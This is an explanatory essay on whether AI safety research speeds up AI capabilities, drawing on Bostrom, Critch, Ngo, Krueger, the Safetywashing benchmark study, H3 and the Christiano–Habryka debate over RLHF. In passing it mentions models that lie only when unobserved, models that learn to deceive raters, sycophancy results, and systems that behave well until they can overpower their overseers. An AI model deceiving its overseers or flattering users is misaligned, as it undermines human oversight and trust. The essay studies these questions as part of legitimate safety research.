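# Should AI Safety Researchers Avoid Work That Could Advance AI Capabilities?

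## What is the choice between risking harm and holding back?

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of it also makes those systems better at ordinary tasks, and people who fear powerful AI have argued for years about whether safety researchers should do such work.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a way to train a language model so that it lies less. The new model admits when it doesn't know an answer, stops inventing sources and reports its own mistakes. That helps safety, because people can only oversee a system whose reports they can trust. It also makes the model worth more to customers such as law firms and software teams. The company earns more and spends part of the money on training a larger model, and rivals copy the method within months.

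The researcher can go wrong in two ways. If she releases the method, the extra money and better models may lead to dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. If she withholds it, other people may build dangerous systems without it at nearly the same time. Which error is more likely, and which is worse, depends on facts about her field that she mostly can't look up.

### The terms of the debate

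"AI safety" has meant different things. In *Alignment and safety, part one*, David Krueger recalls that researchers adopted the phrase around 2015, in his view partly to make worries about human extinction respectable by grouping them with problems like self-driving car crashes. The dispute over spillover is about the narrower sense, work to lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Alignment is the part of that work that tries to give an AI system the goals its makers intend.

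Capabilities are what a system can do across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning and coding, as distinct from how safely it does them. A capability spillover is an advance in capabilities that results from safety work (much of the literature calls it a "capabilities externality"). Spillover matters because it may shorten timelines, the time left until AI systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

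The counterfactual is what would have happened if the researcher had not done the work, or had not published it. If another laboratory would have found the honesty method four months later, her work caused only the good and harm that came from having it four months earlier.

One answer to her problem is a do-no-harm rule, under which researchers avoid safety work they expect to advance general capabilities, even if its total effect might be good. The drawback is inertia, the safety progress lost when researchers hold back for fear of causing harm.

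The usual standard for judging mixed work is differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, starts from the claim that a watertight ban on a commercially valuable technology is close to impossible in a world with many independent states and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

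Bostrom thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So he proposed "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He wanted vaccines and sensors to come before biological weapons, and defences against self-copying robots before the robots.

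Bostrom did not count AI among the technologies to delay. He thought it was desirable to develop superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) early, because it would help against other risks and because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Others have since applied his principle within AI. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of a textbook on AI safety, advises researchers to watch how their work spills over into capabilities and to speed up safety relative to capabilities. By that standard, the honesty method passes if it helps safety more than it helps capabilities, but judging this requires someone who can tell the two apart.

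### Why people dispute the line between safety and capabilities

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), Andrew Critch argues that no one can draw this line from the technical content alone, because whether an idea makes people safer depends on who receives it and what they do with it. His examples are three goals that sound purely protective but can also increase risk. A user can ask an obedient AI to help write the code for an unsafe one. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, helps developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful AI will give true answers to a person who is assembling something dangerous.

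The honesty method closely fits his third example. One team might use it to question a model about goals it could be hiding, while another might use the same method to get more reliable engineering advice for building the next, larger model.

Critch also argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten timelines, because companies quickly use any technique that makes an AI do what they want, both in their products and in their own development tools. But he denies that shorter timelines always make humanity less safe. Delay can create an overhang, which is capability that existing models, methods or hardware allow but nobody has yet achieved. If computing power accumulates for years before anyone learns to use it for general intelligence, the eventual jump in capability may be abrupt.

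A reader suggested to Critch that aligning AI with human flourishing, rather than with whatever a user wants, might be more helpful than most such work. Critch agreed that this would be valuable but kept his claim. He replied that nobody can adequately check how a purely technical field affects flourishing without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments will use its results.

He argues from examples and long familiarity with the field, without giving any numbers. Work that "almost always shortens timelines" might shorten them by very little. The examples support the narrower claim that labeling a project "safety" is poor evidence about its effect.

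Later papers on misuse accept much of this without concluding that the work should stop. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it an open empirical question whether alignment efforts raise the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors but opposes halting alignment research. It argues that faulty alignment already hurts people and that more autonomous systems could do far more damage.

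Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, reached a similar view of the line by another route. In *Defining alignment research* (2024) he gives three reasons why sorting research by its effects fails:

- Nobody can predict the effects well, since important results tend to matter in several fields at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks.
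- Researchers disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will regard much existing work as useless or harmful, where a more optimistic colleague sees progress.
- Most machine-learning research belongs in neither class, because it improves performance in some narrow area and is unlikely to generalize far.

Ngo proposed placing research on a spectrum from alignment to capabilities according to its approach. Work is closer to the alignment end if it deals with a model's worst behaviour, however rare, and tries to understand the model's internal workings. Engineering that raises average performance is closer to the capabilities end. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with alignment research, which must show that there are things nobody can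 make the system do.

On this test, if the honesty method makes typical answers more honest, it resembles RLHF, which Ngo put in the middle of his scale. If it catches the rare lie that a model tells only when it expects nobody to check, it belongs nearer the alignment end. The scale describes the kind of work, not how much it would advance capabilities, and a deep understanding of a model's internals could speed up capabilities a good deal. Ngo has since given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, writing in *What just happened?* (2026) that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning" over the past decade.

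### The options between doing and refusing

Researchers have more than two choices. Many of the examples below appear in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), an essay whose author thinks most of this caution is misguided.

- She can change the topic. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of the research group Convergence Analysis suggest that interpretability researchers who want to be sure of a net benefit move to safer fields, or to safer corners of their own.
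- She can wait. A commenter on the essay describes doing this with ideas that anyone building human-level AI would have to discover. The commenter keeps such an idea back, perhaps goes on thinking about it, and discusses it more freely once somebody else has published it.
- She can do the work privately. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, decided to keep most new results internal unless it made an explicit decision to release them. An insider later judged the institute too cautious: it had little evidence that sharing ideas with other alignment researchers would end up speeding capabilities at OpenAI.
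- She can share it with a few people. Shovelain and Mckernon recommend this for some interpretability results. The honesty method might go to safety teams at two or three other companies, who could check whether it works on their models.
- She can publish, with or without an assessment of the likely spillover.

Changing topic affects whether the knowledge exists, while privacy, selective sharing and publication affect only who has it and when. The researcher has already found the honesty method, so it is too late to change topic. Privacy also means less inside a company than at a small non-profit. If she keeps the method from rivals but gives it to her employer's product team, she has done little to prevent what she was worried about.

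### Three ways to slow AI

A researcher who shelves her method is trying to slow AI down slightly. This differs from a moratorium, though people often argue about the two as if they were the same. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* distinguishes three kinds of slowdown by whom they affect.

A government regulation or ban covers everyone within the law's reach, including companies that dismiss the risk. A voluntary agreement covers only the developers worried enough to sign it, as would be the case if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to pause capabilities work. A researcher can also withdraw individually by turning down a job, dropping a line of research or not publishing an alignment paper, but that covers only one person.

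An argument for one of these does not carry over to the others. A government can halt the training of larger models while letting safety work continue, whereas a worried researcher who withdraws stops her own safety work and little else. So someone can consistently support a worldwide pause and think it pointless for a single researcher to stay silent. Objections don't carry over neatly either. Bostrom's doubts about bans applied most clearly to technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants, but training a leading AI system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which gives a regulator more to inspect.

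The essay's author considers nearly all individual withdrawal from AI research highly counterproductive. The author argues that if the people who take the risk seriously leave, those who remain will care less about it, and few experts will back a later proposal for a government pause. But the author leaves readers to judge how much time withdrawal would gain, which is a serious gap in an argument that weighs benefits against drawbacks. The commenter who waits before publishing agrees that most of the drawbacks are real, but adds that companies would presumably make somewhat slower progress without these people, and wants each case judged separately.

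### A question that few have studied

For some years the prevailing attitude toward advancing capabilities was relaxed. In August 2019 Krueger posted a project proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, reporting something like a consensus that safety researchers, at least those within mainstream machine learning, need not worry much about advancing capabilities, and that newcomers might even do so to build a career. The best argument he knew was that somebody else would probably do the same work, likely within six months. Krueger mostly agreed. He had avoided ambitious capabilities projects out of worry, and had always seen someone else carry out the idea soon afterwards.

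He was concerned that, as far as he knew, nobody had evaluated the question thoroughly. He thought motivated reasoning and groupthink could plausibly explain the consensus. People who want to continue their research have a motive to find it harmless, and colleagues who see nobody else worrying tend not to worry either. He suggested that one to four people look into the question, for up to two years if it proved tractable. They would write guidelines on when and how much to worry about spillover, and on whether the worry should stop a project or change how its results are released.

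No study of that scope seems to have followed, though several works take up a part of it. Some safety papers include an appendix answering set questions about the balance between safety and capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), which studies how AI can learn from specialised human feedback, says in its appendix that better models of human preferences might bring further capability gains and hasten existential risk. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal states, names a more diffuse danger, that people might worry less about deceptive AI and that developers or countries might then race harder. The answers are candid, but both sets of authors were assessing their own work, and both published it.

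In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) also want measurements, and ask anyone who introduces a new safety test to report how closely its scores track general capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) bases a funding rule on that measure, while conceding that capability and alignment "are not canonically distinguishable". A fund would pay only for projects whose correlation with capabilities stays under a ceiling. The ceiling would have to drop as the shortfall in safety grew, and it could rise for work that produced more safety per unit of capabilities spillover. This comes close to the kind of guideline Krueger wanted, although it is meant for funders and so far exists only as a mathematical model.

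Ngo's account gives some support to Krueger's suspicion about motives. He recalls "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside AI companies and admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, though this is one participant's account, and an angry one. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests a bias in the other direction, in which fear of making things worse leads researchers to believe flimsy stories about harm and doubt equally flimsy ones about benefit. Both suspicions may be right about different people, but they don't establish how much spillover there is.

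## How can safety research make AI more capable, and how much of this has been measured?

Safety work can advance AI capabilities in several ways. For example, it can produce a training method that makes a model better at its job, or publicity that attracts investors. Researchers have documented examples of some of these effects, but most published measurements test only whether the models that score well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones.

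### Methods that improve performance directly

Safety research improves capabilities most directly when a safety technique also makes a model better at ordinary tasks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the example of training on human preferences. People who rate a model's summaries, answers and code tend to favour the more competent output, so a model trained on their ratings becomes more competent. RLHF is the best-known case, but companies also use human feedback to improve search engines, advertising systems and translation services.

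A less familiar example is scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. One idea is to grade each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer, so that a supervisor can catch bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Grading the steps can also make a model better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly call work of this kind "scalable oversight", and cite Math-Shepherd (2023), a method that checks and rewards each step of a solution without human labels. It's hard to tell how much safety research contributed here, since anyone who wants a model to do better at mathematics has a reason to grade its steps.

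### Reliability that makes a model easier to sell

Safety research can help a developer earn more from a model without changing its abilities, because customers will trust the model with more of their work. People have argued that if poor robustness (the ability to cope with unusual or hostile conditions) keeps self-driving cars off the road, then robustness research opens the market for them. The honesty method would open up legal work in the same way.

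Strong evidence supports the last step of this route, from more computing power to more capable models. Ren and colleagues found a 96.5% correlation between training compute and general capability among the base models they examined, meaning models without further training as chat assistants. They didn't measure the earlier steps, from a safety improvement to higher sales and from higher sales to more computing power.

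### Interpretability and the H3 design

Defenders of interpretability have argued that it has not improved the accuracy of any leading model. Others expect this to change and cite H3, a language-model design, as an early sign.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) studied why state space models lagged behind Transformers, the dominant design for language models. A Transformer relies on attention, which compares every word with every other word, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary, which takes less computation but tends to lose details.

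The diagnosis came from interpretability. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied induction heads, small mechanisms inside Transformers that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They argued that this ability accounts for most of a Transformer's skill at picking up patterns from its prompt. Fu and colleagues used two toy tests of it:

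- In the induction-head test, a model reads a string of letters with a special marker somewhere in it. When the marker comes up again at the end, the model must recall which letter followed it the first time.
- In the associative-recall test, the model reads pairs such as a 2, c 4, b 3 and d 1. It then sees "a" and must answer "2".

Attention scored 100% on both tests. On the induction-head test, two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would score 5%. Fu and colleagues then designed the H3 layer to remember what came after a particular word and to compare words across the text. It scored 100% on the induction-head test and 99.8% on the other.

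The improvement carried over to real text. On a collection of web pages, H3 had a perplexity of 21.0 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better). The older state space designs scored 24.0 and 24.9, and a Transformer scored 20.6.

The paper says that interpretability research, which studies the mechanisms inside language models, and similar work "have informed the design of H3" and the choice of toy tests. It also credits linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation, and older recurrent networks. The associative-recall test goes back to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, which was not safety research.

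Interpretability contributed to H3, but it's less clear how much it contributed to the paper's most striking result. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 layers for the rest beat the Transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. Fu and colleagues also tested a hybrid that used the older design that had scored 6.8% on the induction-head test. It reached 19.8, so most of the advantage over the Transformer didn't depend on the layer that interpretability had inspired. The H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a Transformer, but this came from the running summary, which state space models already had.

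The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models had at the time. The paper is good evidence that interpretability can inspire a better design, but it doesn't establish that the design improves the most capable systems.

### Safety tests that become targets

Researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly for experiments in scalable oversight. They wanted questions so hard that people would struggle to check a model's answers. These questions are also a good test of scientific ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, uses GPQA as one of two tests of what a model knows.

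Developers can compete for high scores on a popular benchmark. GPQA is a tool for oversight research, but if developers train models to do well on it, it directs effort towards capabilities. How much difference this makes is uncertain, because developers would presumably have found other hard science questions without GPQA.

A benchmark's creators have little control over how others use it. In one set of questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. A second set supplies the missing information for comparison. Scores on the second set correlate strongly with general capability (76.8%), but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

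### Publicity

Safety research can also draw money and talent into AI by showing what AI can do. The usual example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. Its success drew billions of dollars into rival projects, though people disagree about how much of this to blame on safety research.

Safety research can advance AI capabilities by attracting attention and investment, even without producing a new technique. A team that demonstrates a dangerous ability to warn the public also shows rival developers that the ability is within reach. Even warning that AI could end humanity draws attention to how powerful the technology might become. The effect of publicity is especially hard to measure because investors rarely have a single reason for investing. It is also hard to write a rule about publicity, because a researcher who counted all attention as harm would have to keep quiet about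 the danger.

### Measuring the overlap between safety and capability

*Safetywashing* is named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks make this easy, Ren and colleagues checked whether more capable models automatically score better on them.

They first gave each model a single capabilities score. They put the results from twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. They then used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the direction along which the models differed most. The score of model *i* is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its twelve rescaled results.

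One number summarised the models fairly well: it accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. A small chat model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the best model in the sample, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then ran the safety benchmarks on the same models, flipping scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer. For each benchmark they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which compares how the two measures rank the models. A value of 100% means identical rankings, 0% means no relation, and −100% means that the most capable model is the least safe. These are some of the results for chat models:

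| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Logical inference, with examples chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
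| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

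Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The correlation with capability was almost the same for ETHICS as for MMLU (83.2%), a general knowledge test that is itself part of the capabilities score. Scores also correlated with training compute, at 81.6% for ETHICS and 83.1% for TruthfulQA, so a developer could improve on either test by training a larger model.

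The negative results are evidence against the idea that progress in capabilities makes models safer in every way. More capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability while tests of how it behaves may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. Their results on RuLES, which tests whether models obey simple rules, partly support Ngo's idea that alignment work deals with worst cases. The correlation with capability fell from 41.6% on the basic questions to 16.1% when users tried to trick the model into breaking the rules. But ANLI also consists of difficult cases, and newer models get those right simply by being more capable.

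### Why a correlation is not a measure of spillover

These figures describe finished models, so they don't show what a researcher's project would change. A high correlation for TruthfulQA means that capable models tend to avoid misconceptions, not that teaching a model to avoid misconceptions makes it more capable. The influence may run mostly from capabilities to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pretraining, which makes models more accurate, also makes them more robust and easier to monitor.

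A low correlation doesn't guarantee that research is harmless, either. *Safetywashing* left out transparency research because the field had no well-established benchmarks, so the paper's method would have missed how interpretability influenced H3. It would also miss any harm from publicity or higher sales.

The choice of models also affects the results. All 26 chat models had openly available weights, and eight weren't independent cases because they came from one family, Qwen-1.5. The 26 models ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Across so wide a range, large models will do better on almost any test that requires careful reading. Among a few leading models of similar ability, the same test might measure something other than general capability.

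Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a more direct check on individual projects. A researcher measures her method's effect on both a safety metric and a test of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. If only the safety metric rises, the method has improved the balance between safety and capabilities, but if both rise, the effect on overall risk is unclear. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model is given input unlike its training data. More accurate image models are generally better at this, but some methods improve it without a substantial gain in accuracy.

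This comes much closer to measuring spillover because it isolates the method's effect, but it still covers only the direct route. The work on induction heads would have passed, since explaining how a Transformer works doesn't change its scores. The benefit to capabilities came later, when other people used the explanation to design something new.

### Studies since 2024

Newer studies support the finding that some kinds of safety don't come automatically with capability, though they use different tests and their results aren't directly comparable. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to do dangerous things when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. This fits the suggested difference between knowledge and behaviour. But *PropensityBench*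 uses the LMArena rating to measure general capability, while *Safetywashing* lists the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that safety sometimes falls as particular capabilities improve, and interprets this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety, especially where developers push hard for efficient reasoning. The evidence for a general trade-off is thin. The study compares 18 models, and Anthropic's Claude models did very well on safety despite being among the leading systems. It also attributes changes between versions of a model largely to how alignment training interacts with training for specialized tasks, which would make a fall in safety partly a result of developers' choices.

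The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks of agent safety on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The three benchmarks with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently, so whether safer models are more capable depends on the benchmark. After adjusting for general knowledge, the study found no link between any of these three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks, but with so few models, it could easily have missed a moderate link.

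The study also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, scores on two of the safety tests, R-Judge and AgentHarm, seemed negatively correlated (−0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A more basic problem is that a weak correlation with capability means little if the test doesn't measure safety well. On R-Judge, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets a better headline score than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe cases from unsafe ones to some degree.

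### Splitting truthfulness into parts

A safety goal that overlaps with capabilities may contain a part that doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into three:

- Accuracy means being right about the world. Improving it clearly advances general capabilities.
- Calibration means having the right amount of confidence. A calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time.
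- Honesty means reporting what the model itself takes to be true, even if it's mistaken.

One proposal is for safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others. The results in *Safetywashing* suggest that researchers can separate calibration from accuracy if they choose the right metric. The Brier score, a common metric, depends on both. It is the average of (p − c)² + p(1 − p), where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it's right at that level of confidence. The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model's answers become more accurate and its confidence rises to match.

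Suppose one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, while another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration term of the Brier score is zero for each. But their Brier scores are 0.21 and about 0.05, and because lower is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric based on the calibration term alone.

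Honesty is harder to isolate, because a tester has to know what the model takes to be true, and most truthfulness tests only check whether the answer is right. Results also depend on how a test scores non-answers. When chat models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation with capabilities was 32.8% if testers counted only whether the answers were true. It rose to 72.9% if the answers also had to be informative, so that "I have no comment" got no credit. For base models, the stricter scoring lowered the correlation instead. The choice of scoring rule matters for the honesty method, which teaches a model to admit when it doesn't know, because the same change in behaviour could look like a safety gain under one rule and a loss of performance under the other.

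### Does commercial value count as capability?

Paul Christiano, who did early research on learning from human feedback, objects that work on honesty and robustness also has large spillovers. He argues that models that confidently make false statements are unusable for many purposes, so a more honest model is worth a lot to the company selling it. Unreliability also keeps machine learning out of many applications, he says, so any robustness research that fixes this in practice makes the products more valuable.

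Hendrycks replies that making a model more valuable is different from making it more generally capable. By his definition, general capabilities help with almost any task, and researchers can measure them. He accepts that safer systems sell better and that this could bring dangerous AI sooner, but thinks the effect is very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. Christiano thinks "capabilities" is far too vague a term if it covers whatever makes AI more valuable in the short term. He also doesn't think this kind of spillover is a good reason to avoid the work.

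Hendrycks's definition has a practical advantage, because a researcher can test whether her method changes a model's reasoning ability before she publishes. She can't run a similar test for its effect on an industry's revenue, but that effect could still be large. If the honesty method leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, it passes his test, and the law firms will still buy more access to the model. Whether the extra sales bring dangerous systems noticeably closer depends on how much unreliability was holding back sales, and on how much of the new income the developer spends on training.

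## Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

People have argued about RLHF in more detail than any other case of capability spillover, because it contributed to ChatGPT and the investment that followed. In early 2023, Christiano, who led much of the early work, debated its effects with Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. They agreed that the work had sped up AI but disagreed about how much, and all their figures are guesses.

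### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives a hand-picked example. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments.

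To fix this, they trained GPT-3 further in three steps and called the result InstructGPT:

1. People wrote good answers. A team of about 40 contractors answered some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. People ranked the model's answers. Contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and put them in order. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings and give each answer a score.
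3. The reward model trained the language model. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score higher.

The reward model uses a formula to turn rankings into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible.

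In the third step, the language model is trained to maximise r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₁(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y, π₁(y|x) is the probability that the model from step 1 would have given it, and β sets how heavily to penalise drift from the step 1 model. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

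Much of the dispute about ChatGPT is over whether the first step would have been enough.

### From video games to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied human feedback to Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. The paper cites earlier experiments with human feedback, going back to 2009, and follows the general approach of a 2012 study. The 2017 paper's main contribution was to make that approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

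OpenAI then applied human feedback to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, perhaps partly because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

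A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported better results on Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised training. Some of the difference was due to length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries.

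InstructGPT extended the method to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. The reinforcement learning used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from the time, said that even people who cared only about capabilities should take an interest.

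The comparison between the small model and the large one shows only which model's answers people preferred, on prompts that were mostly requests for writing and ideas. RLHF made the model worse on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step. By Hendrycks's definition of general capabilities, RLHF was hardly an advance. It mostly made abilities that GPT-3 already had easier to use.

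The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning. When Ouyang and colleagues compared all the versions, the RLHF model ranked first, followed by the supervised fine-tuned model, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and GPT-3 alone.

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not in others. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, its answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but much more when instructed to be toxic. During training, the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness.

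ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. OpenAI said it had trained the chatbot with the same methods as InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The chatbot was free, and by some estimates it had 100 million users by January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). Microsoft was already building the technology into Office and its search engine, Bing, through a $10 billion deal with OpenAI.

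### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected basic versions to run into trouble because people can't judge consequences they don't understand, and because a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to dismissed the approach because they thought human ratings cost too much. As long as they believed that, they weren't interested in the deeper problems.

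His first argument for RLHF was that researchers need to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails. Few people will be persuaded by a warning that human feedback will eventually reward deception if nobody has made human feedback work. Once it works, researchers can pair a capable model with a weak overseer and watch for ways the model misleads the overseer. In a mild early case, Ziegler and colleagues' summarization model learned a trick that satisfied its raters.

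His second argument was that more ambitious proposals use the same parts. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people rate work that is too hard to rate alone. Both need a way to train a model on scarce and expensive human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues also called RLHF an important building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems. Christiano added that safety researchers who avoid anything useful will never learn to put complicated ideas into practice.

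He didn't think this justified all work on RLHF. He wanted researchers to show that a project addressed a real failure of alignment, rather than assume that better RLHF meant better alignment.

As for the harms, he argued that RLHF wasn't yet important to AI companies' revenue, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected that others would have adopted it anyway by the time it became important. He also thought holding it back would have created an overhang.

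Christiano has since described a miscalculation that weakens his case. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about the size of Curie, a version of GPT-3 with roughly 6.7 billion parameters. He was wrong by about a factor of 100. Most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF failed with GPT-3 and only began to succeed with later models. Safety researchers could therefore have spent those years on methods suited to smaller models and let others develop RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument that the work didn't have much impact. The delay also weakens his second argument, because an early start on shared parts helps less if nobody can use them for years.

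### Days, weeks or months

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He meant added spending across the whole industry, including inside Google, not the Microsoft deal, which happened to be the same size.

To defend it, he guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. He supposed that this total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that successful products accounted for half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. The $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount, and he thought that share was reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

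Christiano had first objected that if every influence on AI got this much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He later saw a flaw in the objection. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². He also accepted $10 billion as an increase of 2% to 5% on Habryka's total. They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring powerful AI:

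| What the guess covers | Who made it | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment for one year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment generally | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | About 8–16 weeks |

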